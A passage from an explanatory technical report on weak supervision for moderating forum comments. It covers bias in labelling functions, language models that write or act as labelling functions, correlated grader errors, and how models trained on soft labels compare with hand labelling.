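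Gordon and colleagues used ratings from individual people, so their results don't directly apply to labelling functions. The forum could, more simply, group its functions by the standard they express. One label model for functions about personal attacks and another for functions about swearing would give each comment two labels. The moderators could then decide openly which label leads to removal, and change the decision later without relabelling the archive. The agreement method would need at least three functions with independent errors in each group.

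The panel's final verdicts can also hide disagreement during testing. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merging evaluators' judgements into one score brings back the problem of the majority label. The forum can avoid this by comparing the model with each panellist's first vote as well as the final verdict.

### Functions that work better for some groups

A function can treat people unequally even when everyone accepts the rule it implements. Shin and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses credit scores to label loan applications. Immigrants have usually had less time to build a credit history, so a threshold that works well for other applicants may misjudge them. On the forum, A similarly misses some members' reports of abuse because of how they word them.

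The basic label model gives each function a single accuracy for all examples. Shin and colleagues instead assume that a function works best on one kind of example, which they call its centre, and becomes less accurate further away. They replace θ*ⱼ* with

θ*ⱼ* / (1 + *d*)

where *d* is the distance between the example and the centre. In this model, a function that is right 90% of the time at its centre is right 75% of the time at a distance of 1, 63% at a distance of 3 and 55% at a distance of 9.

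They used this model to prove that labelling functions can be arbitrarily unfair even when the data is fair. Suppose that two groups have equally predictable true labels, but one group's recorded features lie further from the centre. As that distance grows, the function's accuracy for that group approaches 50%, the same as guessing, while its accuracy for the other group stays the same. A model trained on the true labels could still be perfectly fair.

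The pattern also appeared in real data. Shin and colleagues wrote functions for Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether people have a high income. One function was 90% to 100% accurate for one group and 60% to 70% accurate for the other.

Their correction changes the votes before the label model combines them:

1. Split the examples by group and estimate each function's accuracy in each group, using the agreement method from the previous section.
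2. Leave a function's votes unchanged if the difference between the groups is below a chosen threshold.
3. If the difference is larger, shift the examples from the group with lower accuracy so that, as a whole, they resemble the other group. The technique, called optimal transport, finds the shift that moves the examples as little as possible.
4. For each shifted example, find the most similar real example in the other group and copy the function's vote on it.
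5. Train the label model and final model on the corrected votes as usual.

For the bank, this means finding a non-immigrant applicant in a comparable position and using the credit function's vote on that person. The researchers tried two ways of shifting the examples, a linear formula and a more flexible method called Sinkhorn, as well as a version that skips step 3.

The table gives the results for Adult and for Bank Marketing, which contains records of a bank's sales campaigns. The parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people the model labels positive. The opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of actual positives the model finds. Smaller gaps mean more equal treatment.

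| Dataset | Training labels | Accuracy | F1 | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | True labels | 0.824 | 0.564 | 0.216 | 0.331 |
| | Functions, uncorrected | 0.717 | 0.587 | 0.475 | 0.325 |
| | Corrected, no shift | 0.720 | 0.592 | 0.439 | 0.273 |
| | Corrected, linear shift | 0.560 | 0.472 | 0.893 | 0.980 |
| | Corrected, Sinkhorn shift | 0.723 | 0.590 | 0.429 | 0.261 |
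| Bank Marketing | True labels | 0.912 | 0.518 | 0.128 | 0.117 |
| | Functions, uncorrected | 0.674 | 0.258 | 0.543 | 0.450 |
| | Corrected, no shift | 0.876 | 0.550 | 0.106 | 0.064 |
| | Corrected, linear shift | 0.892 | 0.304 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| | Corrected, Sinkhorn shift | 0.847 | 0.515 | 0.122 | 0.080 |

The simplest version of the correction raised accuracy on Bank Marketing by 20 points and cut the parity gap by four fifths. On Adult, the best version barely changed accuracy and left the parity gap at twice the level that true labels produced. The linear shift made the results on Adult much worse. The researchers suspect that it failed because the data stores categories as columns of zeros and ones, which distorts the distances between people.

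They then turned each record into a sentence and used a language model to measure similarity. This cut the linear version's parity gap on Adult from 0.893 to 0.015 and raised its accuracy to 0.700. The Sinkhorn version reached an accuracy of 0.782 with a parity gap of zero, but its F1 fell to 0.448. True labels gave a gap of 0.216, so a gap of zero makes the groups' results more equal than they are in the data, which goes beyond undoing the functions' bias.

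A parity gap alone doesn't prove that a labelling function discriminates, because what is fair depends on why the groups differ. Salimi and colleagues give the example of the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a higher share of men than women to graduate school in 1973. Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected more applicants, and the figures within departments slightly favoured women.

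On Civil Comments, which is closer to the forum's task, another danger is that a model can achieve high accuracy and small gaps by flagging almost no comments, because only about a tenth are positive. The uncorrected functions produced a parity gap of 0.560, compared with 0.083 for the dataset's own labels. The Sinkhorn version reduced the gap to 0.028 and raised accuracy from 0.854 to 0.882, but F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.047. On HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech, the same version narrowed both gaps and raised accuracy and F1.

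The forum would need to check two assumptions behind the correction. The first is that the matched examples deserve the same label, which may be false if a phrase is friendly in one dialect and insulting in another. The second is that a function's accuracy can be estimated from its agreement with the others. If several functions mistake the same dialect for rudeness, step 2 will leave the votes unchanged.

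Collecting more comments from that group may not help while the labels remain biased. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), biased labels harmed fairness considerably more than having too few examples from a group. Even when the label bias was weak, the opportunity gap was smaller with the disadvantaged group left out of training than with it fully included. The forum should therefore correct its functions before gathering more examples.

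### Does inspection solve the problem?

Defenders of labelling functions can reply that written rules are at least open to inspection. This works well for function D, because anyone who reads it can see that it penalises swearing, compare it with the forum's rule and object. Moderators who know that A follows the rule closely should also be suspicious when the label model's estimate of its accuracy is 61%.

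Reading the code works less well for finding unequal accuracy. A credit-score threshold applies the same rule to every applicant, and nothing in the code shows that it misjudges immigrants. The errors depend on how the rule fits people's circumstances, so a reviewer who knows those circumstances might suspect a problem but would need data to confirm it. Reading the code is even less useful when a function calls a classifier, because the classifier's biases show up only in tests like the one on Perspective API.

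Hand labels can also be inspected if the team records who gave them. Gordon and colleagues could calculate from such records that the average comment's annotators were 74% white, and could change whose opinions counted. The forum would benefit from having both these records and written rules, since the records show who held an opinion and the rules show what their writers counted as a reason.

The moderators can test the reply by measuring each function's accuracy separately for each group in the gold set. For A, they could compare reports of abuse by fluent and less fluent writers. The panel can judge fluency from the text without asking members for personal details. With 50 votes in each group, a difference between 95% and 65% would stand out, but one between 95% and 85% could easily be due to chance. The moderators should add more comments from small groups to the gold set before concluding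 that a function treats everyone alike.

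## Using language models to write labelling functions or act as them

The moderators can use a language model in two ways. They can ask it to write labelling functions as code, check the code and run it over the archive without using the model again. Or they can send the model the forum's rule with each comment and count its answer as a vote, which makes the model itself a labelling function. Writing code gives the moderators rules they can read. Using the model's answers as votes lets them label comments that no keyword rule covers, but they have to pay for a model call on every comment and can inspect less of how each vote was produced.

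### Asking for code instead of labels

ALCHEmist (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model a description of the task and asks it to write small labelling programs. According to the paper's title, this is 500 times cheaper than having a model annotate the data. DataSculpt (Guan, Chen and Koudas, 2025) puts a few examples in the prompt and builds a larger collection of keyword and pattern rules over repeated requests.

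Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, compared both systems with their own, EXPONA. They found that the older systems' functions often looked only for obvious words. For example, one ALCHEmist function for Yelp reviews searched for phrases such as "great service" and "rude staff". No function from either system voted on a review complaining that a business had closed to the public while its storefront still advertised opening hours. The forum's functions likewise miss "Did your parents do your thinking for you too?"

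EXPONA tries to fill the gap by mixing three kinds of function. It needs a seed set, a small sample of hand-labelled examples, and works as follows:

1. GPT-4.1 receives a short task description and the names of the labels, and writes keyword functions.
2. The system trains small classifiers on word frequencies, each on a different random part of the seed set.
3. It trains more small classifiers on numerical representations of meaning from BERT, an older language model.
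4. Each classifier abstains when its confidence is below a cut-off, which the system chooses by weighing precision against coverage, with most of the weight on precision.
5. The system discards any function whose accuracy on the seed set is below 90% of the best accuracy for its kind. It then applies a looser limit across all three kinds and generates replacements, aiming for 20 functions of each kind.
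6. Snorkel combines the votes.

Lam and colleagues tested the systems on eleven datasets, including spam, product sentiment, news topics and biomedical text. The table gives the final model's F1 on six of them, averaged across classes and weighted by class size. "Seed only" is a small neural network trained only on the hand-labelled examples.

| Dataset | Seed examples | Seed only | ALCHEmist | DataSculpt | EXPONA |
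|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam | 18 | 0.713 | 0.823 | 0.658 | 0.870 |
| Financial comments | 87 | 0.504 | 0.544 | 0.491 | 0.617 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 241 | 0.355 | 0.178 | 0.230 | 0.365 |
| Yelp reviews | 570 | 0.817 | 0.841 | 0.366 | 0.853 |
| PubMed articles | 750 | 0.806 | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.806 |
| News topics | 1,800 | 0.805 | 0.693 | 0.773 | 0.827 |

EXPONA came first or tied for first on all eleven datasets. But the seed-only model was within 0.05 of it on nine, and the two large gains were on the datasets with 18 and 87 seed examples. ALCHEmist beat the seed-only model on four datasets and DataSculpt on one. A competitor ran the older systems, and ALCHEmist starts from a task description without a seed set, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. Still, a forum that already has several hundred panel verdicts should first train a simple model on some of them to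 see whether generated functions add anything.

In EXPONA, the functions that GPT-4.1 wrote performed almost as well alone as all three kinds of function did together. Their F1 was 0.576 on financial comments, compared with 0.612 for all three kinds, and 0.739 on film reviews, compared with 0.748. The choice of language model mattered somewhat more on film reviews, where the full system's F1 was 0.756 with GPT-5 and 0.717 with Gemma3-4B, a much smaller model.

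On a dataset of user requests, raising the number of generated functions of each kind from 5 to 40 increased coverage from 92% to nearly 100%, but the quality of the combined labels peaked at 20 of each kind. Lam and colleagues attribute the decline after that to redundant and noisy functions.

None of the eleven tasks involves judging whether a text breaks a rule. For a task that does, a description such as "find attacks in forum comments" in the first step leaves the definition of an attack to the model, which might write a function that flags swearing or harsh words about an argument. The moderators should put the full rule in the prompt, including the exception for reports of abuse, and then check each function against it. They can check 20 keyword functions in an afternoon, but DataSculpt produced 78 to 216 functions on the nine datasets where each text has a single label.

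The filter in the fifth step can also remove a function that encodes an exception. Suppose three of the 300 comments in the forum's seed set report abuse. A function that recognises such reports and gets one wrong has a measured accuracy of 67%. If the best keyword function is right 90% of the time, the limit is 81%, and the filter discards the only function that protects people who report abuse. The moderators should exempt functions of this kind from the filter and test them on a larger set of relevant comments.

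### Writing rules as configuration

*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people and a language model write labelling functions in the same simple format instead of code. The user groups phrases into sets and writes rules that connect the sets to labels. In the paper's example, the set "support" includes "agree with" and "trust", and the set "negation" includes "not". One rule maps "support" to the label "favour". Another maps "negation" followed by "support" to "against", so the system labels "I do not agree with Smith being president" as opposition to Smith.

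When two rules match, the longer one wins, which makes exceptions easy to write. The moderators could map the set "insult" to "attack", and the sequence "report, insult" to "no attack". "He called me an idiot" matches both rules, so the second one decides. Within that function, no number of insults can override the exception for that phrase, but other functions can still outvote it when the label model combines them. The format is poorly suited to implied meaning and to evidence spread over several sentences, so a post from the member who quotes an insult and writes "Please remove it" in the next sentence would be hard to label correctly.

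DALL also chooses which examples the user should look at. It offers three selections:

- The tenth of the examples where a model trained on the current labels is least sure which of its two leading labels is right.
- The tenth where the labelling functions disagree most.
- All examples on which every function abstains.

For these examples, a language model suggests a label and gives a reason. It also finds more phrases for each set and proposes new functions. The user accepts, edits or ignores each suggestion.

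Li and colleagues compared DALL with Snorkel and with Doccano, a tool for labelling examples by hand, by giving each tool to a group of nine people. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo label the data on its own. On 370 restaurant reviews, DALL ended with about the same accuracy as Doccano and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and was clearly more accurate than Snorkel. On 10,000 tweets, DALL reached 85% accuracy well before the others. Another nine people reused the functions they had written for the restaurant reviews and reached high accuracy quickly, since much of the vocabulary of praise and complaint carries over to tweets.

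In a second test, with 18 people and a set of news articles, accuracy rose when the researchers added example selection and again when they added the language model. Participants said they often followed the model's suggestions to correct labels in batches, so some of the second gain may come from the model's own labels rather than from better functions. Everyone in the studies had a background in computer science. DALL has therefore not been tested with moderators who lack one, which is the test that matters most to the forum. One participant said it took a while to understand how to configure the functions.

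### Letting the model vote

A prompted labelling function is mostly a question to a language model. In the forum's version, the model would receive the rule, the comment and the earlier posts in the thread, and would answer "attack", "no attack" or "unsure", which counts as an abstention. Such a function can vote on the remark about someone's parents, on which A, B and C all abstain.

Letting a labelling function answer "unsure" is probably worth the lost votes. When Lam and colleagues forced EXPONA's functions to vote on every example, F1 fell from 0.870 to 0.782 on YouTube spam and also fell on the other two datasets they tested. Coverage was 100% even when functions could abstain, because at least one function voted on each example. Their functions were mostly small classifiers, and a language model may be worse at abstaining when it should.

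Using a language model to write labelling functions costs far less than running models on every example. EXPONA spent between half a cent and 13 cents on GPT-4.1 per 1,000 examples, because the model writes functions and is not run on most of the data. *SALUS*, which looks for errors in database benchmarks, runs four language models on every item, at about $33 per 1,000 items with leading models and about $4 with older, cheaper ones. At those rates, labelling an archive of 50,000 comments would cost at most $6.50 with generated code, compared with $1,660 with four leading models or $195 with four older ones. The forum's prompts would be shorter than prompts that describe a whole database, so its bill for the four models would probably be lower, but it would still grow with every comment.

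The moderators also lose some ability to inspect the decision, because they can read the question but not the steps that lead to the answer. A model can write a reason beside its vote, as DALL's does, which may show that it has misread the rule. But the written reason may not be what produced the vote.

SALUS keeps more of the process readable by having its models produce output that code can check. Each benchmark item has a question, a database and a reference answer, which is an SQL query. The four models write their own queries and do not vote on the reference answer. Forty-three labelling functions then check for evidence of an error, and one more takes a majority of their votes. Some functions compare the queries' results, some compare their structure, and others check the reference query against the question, for instance whether a question that begins "how many" has a query that returns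 a count.

The forum could copy this design by asking a model whom a harsh word describes and who first wrote a quoted phrase, then having a short program turn the answers into a vote. The moderators could then see which answer was wrong. The drawback is one that Balagopalan and colleagues measured in people. Applying a formula to people's factual answers produced more findings of violations than asking people for the verdict directly. A forum that uses both kinds of question can compare the results with the panel's verdicts.

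### Whether to keep a label model

Some teams now skip combining votes. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (Macalaba, Solatorio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding mentions of surveys, registries and other datasets in humanitarian reports and World Bank documents. A small existing model first marked every phrase that might be a mention, using a deliberately low threshold. GPT-4o then judged each phrase in context, rejected the bad ones and corrected where the others began and ended. The researchers added synthetic examples and trained the small model on the result, so the finished system doesn't need GPT-4o.

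GPT-4o worked from written instructions that resemble a norm, with a core principle and eleven exclusions. For example, it accepted a food-security survey by the World Food Program and rejected a "displacement dashboard" because a dashboard presents data but is not itself a dataset. The published response format has fields for the verdict and several categories, but no field for a reason.

The synthetic examples included contrasting pairs, such as one sentence where "LSMS" names a survey that researchers analysed and another where "the LSMS team" names the people who carried it out. Moderators could write similar pairs for their rule, using the same insult in a complaint to the moderators and in a direct attack.

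On 1,706 test passages, 74.1% of the dataset mentions that the final model marked were correct, and it found 70.5% of the real ones. In the 129 passages from project documents, only 5 of the 16 mentions it marked were correct, though only seven of those passages mentioned a dataset. The study shows that one judge can supply usable training labels, but not how good the judge was, because Macalaba and colleagues did not measure GPT-4o's agreement with experts or test the system without its corrections or without the synthetic examples. A single judge also produces no conflicting votes that could help identify doubtful labels, and a judge that sees only candidates cannot restore a mention that the first model missed.

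SALUS keeps a label model and adds a further stage. It takes the 500 labels about which Snorkel is most confident and uses them to learn when each language model is reliable. One model may do well on queries that join many tables, for instance, and another on queries with nested parts. The researchers checked a random sample of 200 benchmark items by hand and found 68 errors. Their precision and recall figures imply these counts:

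| Method | Errors found, out of 68 | False alarms, out of 132 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the four language models | 60 | 25 | 0.784 |
| Label model on the 44 functions | 59 | 20 | 0.803 |
| Full system | 62 | 15 | 0.855 |

The label model found one fewer error than the majority vote and raised five fewer false alarms. On a larger set of 298 items, which includes many errors that the benchmark's maintainers had corrected, the two methods had almost identical scores (0.8896 and 0.8895). The comparison also changes both the aggregation method and its inputs, since the label model uses 44 functions and the majority vote uses four raw verdicts. Most of the gain came from the last stage, although that stage depends on the label model for its training data.

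Lam and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the same functions to different methods.

| Method | Film reviews | Financial comments | User requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.756 | 0.561 | 0.618 |
| Dawid and Skene's model | 0.748 | 0.619 | 0.609 |
| Snorkel | 0.752 | 0.602 | 0.607 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.755 | 0.501 | 0.490 |

A label model helped on one dataset out of three. The functions that survive EXPONA's filter probably differ less in accuracy, which leaves less for weights to correct. The forum can therefore start with a majority vote and keep a label model only if it does better on the gold set. Lam and colleagues connect FlyingSquid's two poor results to its assumption that functions err independently, and there are several reasons to doubt that assumption when language models write the functions or act as them.

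### When graders share their mistakes

The SALUS researchers use a calculation to illustrate the appeal of using several models. If four models were each right 65% of the time and erred independently, all four would be wrong about 1.5% of the time (0.35⁴), so a unanimous verdict would be very strong evidence.

Suppose instead that four graders on the forum all misread the same kind of comment, such as polite sarcasm, and that such comments make up 20% of the archive. If each grader is still right 65% of the time overall, it is wrong on about 19% of the remaining comments. Even if those other errors are independent, all four graders are wrong together on 20.1% of comments, 13 times as often as before.

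Shared training data can produce such blind spots, and so can a shared prompt. If the prompt leaves out the rest of the thread, graders built by different companies all lack the same context. A shared database had a similar effect in SALUS, which caught only four of seven errors that came from inconsistent data because all the models queried the same faulty records. It caught all 14 errors that came from ambiguous questions, because the models read the questions differently and their answers diverged.

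Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds little. When the SALUS researchers ran each of their models eight more times on 15 queries, between 3% and 8% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. The repeats show that the verdicts are stable, but a model can make the same mistake every time.

Correlations between votes can be misleading too. In SALUS, the average correlation was 0.57 between votes from functions of the same type and 0.08 between votes from functions of different types. The researchers take the low figure as evidence that the types capture different aspects of quality. But accurate functions should agree, because they follow the same truth. With two equally common classes, the votes of two functions that err independently and are each right 90% of the time have a correlation of 0.64. The correlation falls to about 0.08 if each function is right only 64% of the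 time. To find shared mistakes, the moderators need to compare the graders' errors on the gold set.

Li and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Su, Yu and colleagues that uses the similarity between prompts to estimate which prompted functions depend on one another. This would catch two rewordings of the same question, but not two different questions that expose the same gap in a model's training.

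Another approach borrows the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets whose neighbouring parts tend to align. Like Snorkel's extra weights for related functions, it adds a term for each pair to the standard label model:

*P*(λ₁, …, λₘ, *y*) = (1/*Z*) exp(θ*ᵧ* *y* + Σ θ*ⱼ* λ*ⱼ* *y* + Σ *w*ⱼₖ λ*ⱼ* λₖ)

The coupling *w*ⱼₖ is the extra weight for functions *j* and *k*, and it is zero if they err independently. Take two graders that are each right 80% of the time on attacks and on harmless comments, with both classes equally common. Their joint vote for "attack" is worth less as they share more mistakes:

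| Comments that both get wrong | Odds when both vote "attack" | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| 12% | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| 20% (they always agree) | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

In the middle row, the coupling is 0.65 and each grader's θ falls from 0.69 to 0.45. The result is still a weighted vote, with smaller weights.

Weights are not enough when graders share mistakes on only one class. Suppose both graders tend to miss polite cruelty, so they are both wrong on 16% of attacks but only 4% of harmless comments. Each grader is still right 80% of the time on each class.

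| Votes | Probability if it is an attack | Probability if it is harmless | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "attack" | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| One of each | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Both "no attack" | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

A weighted vote would treat the split as a tie and return 0.5. The correct value is 0.20, because these graders seldom disagree about real attacks, so a split suggests that the comment is harmless. An Ising model can represent this if it has separate couplings for each class, but with ten graders that means 90 couplings, too many for the forum to estimate reliably from a few hundred verdicts.

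A model with a hidden common cause has fewer parameters. It assumes that the graders respond both to the true label and to something else, such as how fluently a comment is written, and it estimates how strongly each grader responds to each. For ten graders, this adds ten parameters instead of 45 or 90. But the votes alone don't show which hidden quantity is the forum's rule and which is fluency, so somebody has to supply human verdicts, as with the functions that reacted to swearing.

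### Spending a few human labels well

The cheapest use of those verdicts is to correct a total. Suppose a grader flags 12% of the archive. On comments that the panel has labelled, it catches 80% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening gives the true share of attacks:

(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

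Here the formula gives (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3%, which the forum could use as the class balance. The SALUS researchers applied the same formula to the November 2025 version of BIRD, a widely used database benchmark. Their system flagged 37.2% of the benchmark's 1,534 items, and after a correction based on 200 hand-checked items the estimate was 37%, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 43%. The interval is wide because 200 labels leave that much uncertainty. The formula does not identify which of the flagged items are wrong.

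To correct individual labels, the moderators could record how often each pattern of votes turns out to be an attack. Four graders with two possible answers each can produce 16 patterns. In the SALUS researchers' set of 298 checked items, 11 of the 16 patterns contained both correct and faulty reference answers, and those 11 accounted for 275 of the items. The researchers used all the hand labels to choose the best verdict for each pattern, which gave the highest F1 possible from the votes alone, 0.911. The full system, which did not use those labels, scored 0.919 because it also used features of each query. The forum could likewise measure each grader's accuracy separately on comments with and without quotation marks.

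People can disagree about the reference labels even when the question seems to have a right answer. Two doctoral students checked whether each SQL query in that set answered its question. They agreed on 86% of the items, and two professors settled the rest. Verdicts on forum posts can't be tested against a database, as SQL queries can.

Shared mistakes also affect which comments the panel should label. DALL selects examples for people to label where a model is unsure, functions disagree or no function votes. A mistake that all the graders share produces a confident, unanimous label, so the first two selections will tend to miss it and the third always will. The moderators should spend part of their budget on comments where the graders disagree, and part on a random sample that includes unanimous verdicts. They should hide the graders' votes from the panel, as they do the functions' votes.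 Macalaba and colleagues had people adjudicate candidates after a language model had judged them, and then manually reviewed conflicts. If a reviewer trusts the model and accepts its mistake, that procedure produces no conflict to review.

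## Training the final model and comparing it with hand labelling

However the moderators combine the votes, they end up with an archive of comments and soft labels that they can use to train the final model. They also need to know whether this model beats one trained on the hand labels they could have produced in the same time.

### Learning from a soft label

For each comment, the model predicts a probability *p* that the comment is an attack, and a loss function measures how bad the prediction is. A common loss is −log *p* if the comment is an attack and −log(1 − *p*) if it is harmless. A soft label *q* leaves both answers open, so Snorkel averages the two losses according to their probabilities:

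loss = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

If half of all comments are attacks, "The new moderator is a clown" has a soft label of 0.8, based on B's vote alone.

| Model's prediction | Loss if it is an attack | Loss if it is harmless | Average with a soft label of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

The average loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.8. If the moderators rounded the label up to "attack", only the loss for "attack" would count, and training would push the model towards certainty based on one vote.

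When every function abstains on a comment, its soft label is just the class balance, so the model learns nothing from it. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski left such examples out of training in *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (2021). In their dataset of news articles that mention married couples, this removed 74% of the training examples.

### When the model goes beyond its rules

Because the final model takes the whole comment as input, it can learn from phrases that no labelling function checks for, such as "for once in your life", if they often accompany insults.

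On four text tasks, Ratner and colleagues found that the final model's recall was on average 43% higher than the label model's. In a project on chemical reactions, recall rose from 21.6% to 39.2% and precision rose too. But on the task about married couples, recall fell slightly and precision fell clearly, so training a final model doesn't always help.

A model can also end up copying its labelling functions. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) took three versions of the language model RoBERTa, pre-trained on 1 million, 10 million and 100 billion words, and trained them on labels from labelling functions. The two with less pre-training struggled to do better than the functions' own labels. The third version's predictions at first matched trusted human labels more than the labels it was trained on, but with further training it increasingly copied the functions' mistakes.

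Developers can prevent this by stopping training early, but they need trusted labels to know when to stop. When Zhu and colleagues used the functions' labels to choose the settings and stopping point, or chose settings at random, none of the five training methods they tested clearly beat the functions' labels.

The kind of error also matters. If B wrongly flags a few gardeners who work as clowns, the model can use the rest of the text to outweigh those mistakes, but it will learn to clear polite cruelty if C does so every time. Scattered errors may explain results like the one in *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images* (2025), where the final model was over 5% more accurate than the label model and each of the vision-language models used as labelling functions.

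### Learning the weights and the model together

A separate label model fixes the soft labels before the final model has seen any text. Rühling Cachay and colleagues built a one-step alternative, WeaSEL, which trains two networks at once:

1. The first network reads a comment and its votes, and gives each function a weight for that comment.
2. The weighted votes produce a soft label.
3. The final model reads only the comment and makes its own prediction.
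4. Each network adjusts itself to agree better with the other's output.

The weights start out almost equal, so the first labels resemble a majority vote. The weights can later vary from comment to comment, so A could, for example, have a high weight on direct insults and a low one on quotations.

The researchers tested WeaSEL on biographies of professors and teachers. One labelling function always gave the true label, and another voted at random. The researchers added up to 2,000 copies of the random one. Snorkel and the three-function method did no better than chance, because the copies all agreed with one another. WeaSEL consistently matched a model trained on the true labels.

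This method can easily detect a function that labels by coin flip, because nothing in a biography predicts the flip. But the forum's functions D and E react to swearing, which the final model can predict well from the text, so the two networks could agree on swearing instead of attacks. WeaSEL was also robust to ten copies of a deliberately misleading function, but neither test covers a group of functions that consistently apply the wrong standard.

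The next table gives F1 scores for final models on real tasks. The "hand labels only" models learned from the small validation set, which the researchers otherwise used to choose settings.

| Task | Hand labels | Hand labels only | Majority vote | Snorkel | WeaSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 2,811 | 20.4 | 40.7 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| Professors and teachers | 250 | 73.3 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
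| Film reviews, 136 functions | 250 | 68.8 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Film reviews, 12 functions | 250 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 500 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 86.6 |

WeaSEL came first on four of the five tasks, but it has practical drawbacks. The two networks can end up producing matching but useless outputs if they train for too long, so the researchers recommend using a small labelled set to decide when to stop. Developers also have to retrain the final model each time they revise a function. For the forum, weights that vary by comment would be harder to inspect than one accuracy per function.

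### Snorkel's early results

Snorkel's developers reported in 2017 that it improved on earlier methods by an average of 132% and came within an average of 3.60% of hand labelling. They measured performance with F1 scores, except for X-rays and tweets. For X-rays they used AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one.

| Task | Earlier method | Snorkel | Hand labels |
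|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in papers | 17.6 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain in patients' notes | 72.2 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 29.4 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in news articles | 15.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal chest X-rays (AUC) | – | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Sentiment of weather tweets (accuracy) | – | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Both averages are relative. The gains over earlier methods were 207%, 13%, 54% and 252%, so two tasks with very low starting scores raised the average a lot. The earlier method was distant supervision in three of the tasks and, for patients' notes, a set of text patterns. The comparison with hand labels covers only the last four tasks, not the first two, which were the real deployments.

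The X-ray result is notable because the final model couldn't have copied the labelling functions. They were applied to the text of radiologists' reports, and the model was given only the images.

Ratner and colleagues also tested whether experts could learn the method quickly. They invited 15 biomedical researchers to a two-day workshop, and 14 wrote labelling functions for the task about married couples. All could program in Python, but 40% of those invited had little or no experience of machine learning. The first day lasted seven hours, including two and a half hours for writing functions. For comparison, Ratner's team trained models on sets of about 2,500 labels from crowd workers, the number that can be produced in seven hours at ten seconds per label.

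The participants' models had an average F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for the models trained on hand-labelled data. Eight of the 14 participants matched or beat the models trained on hand labels. Participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, and the hand-label scores ranged from 11.7 to 29.5. The lowest-scoring participants tended to write functions that rarely returned "no".

The study supports the claim that a day of writing rules can beat a day of labelling, but under conditions that favoured rules. Only about 8% of the examples were positive, so 2,500 labelled examples included roughly 200 married couples. The participants also had a small labelled development set. The final model was an LSTM, an older type of network without the broad knowledge of language that RoBERTa gets from pre-training. A pre-trained model might have learned much more from the same 2,500 labels.

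### The dispute over clean labels

By 2023, many methods for learning from labelling functions used pre-trained models and reported results close to those of full hand labelling. Zhu and colleagues objected that these methods also relied on "clean" labels, meaning trusted human ones, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Some standard datasets supplied thousands of clean labels. The researchers argued that a team with those labels could simply train on them.

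They tested this on eight English datasets from WRENCH, a standard collection for weak supervision. The tasks were to classify news, reviews and questions, identify relationships between things mentioned in a text, and find names. They used RoBERTa throughout and varied the number of clean labels. They trained one model directly on those labels and another with COSINE, one of the best weak supervision methods, which used the clean labels only for validation.

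COSINE performed better than training directly on the clean labels when there were fewer than five per class. With ten per class, direct training did better on three of the four text classification tasks. For identifying relationships, it usually matched COSINE with 10 to 20 labels per class. For finding names, it needed 50 labelled sentences to match COSINE on one dataset and 400 on the other.

Zhu and colleagues then trained on the functions' labels first and the clean labels second. With 50 clean labels per class (or 500 sentences for names), the functions' labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Clean labels that contradicted the functions were especially useful. Performance dropped substantially when more than 70% of the clean labels agreed with the functions' labels.

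Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, repeated the experiment and got similar results. These are four of their accuracy comparisons.

| Task | Clean labels per class | Clean labels only | Functions only | Functions, then clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 5 | 0.630 | 0.819 | 0.794 |
| | 50 | 0.868 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| News topics (4 classes) | 5 | 0.769 | 0.863 | 0.820 |
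| | 50 | 0.875 | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| Question types (6 classes) | 5 | 0.603 | 0.662 | 0.815 |
| | 50 | 0.911 | 0.678 | 0.910 |
| Chemicals and proteins (10 classes) | 5 | 0.420 | 0.518 | 0.573 |
| | 50 | 0.707 | 0.583 | 0.737 |

Zhang and colleagues accepted these numbers but attributed them to the datasets, which had few classes, required little expertise or came with poor labelling functions. They assembled harder tasks and measured the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone matches the better of two methods that use labelling functions. The first method trains only on the functions' output, and the second then trains further on clean labels.

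On four of the six older datasets tested, the crossover came before 200 clean labels. It came after 1,000 on two new datasets, Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, and Amazon31, which sorts product reviews into 31 categories. The third new dataset, Claude9, covers eight kinds of unfair clause in online terms of service. A law student wrote its labelling functions, and training directly on clean labels never caught up with weak supervision, even with all 200 available labels.

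| Task | Clean labels | Clean labels only | Functions, then clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
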